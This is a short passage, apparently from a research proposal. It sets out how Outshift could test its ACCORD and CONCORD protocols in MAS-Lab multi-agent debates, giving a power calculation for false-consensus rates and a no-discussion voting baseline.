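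Outshift could use MAS-Lab to test its protocols by running the same debates with and without ACCORD and CONCORD. If the protocols lowered the rate of false consensus from 75% to 60%, about 150 debates in each condition, all on different questions, would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Running 300 debates with five agents would be fairly cheap.

The results would have to include the share of right answers as well as the rate of false consensus, because a protocol could lower that rate simply by leaving more teams divided, as happened in the larger groups in the flag game. Outshift should also compare both versions with a vote taken before any discussion, which needs neither protocol.
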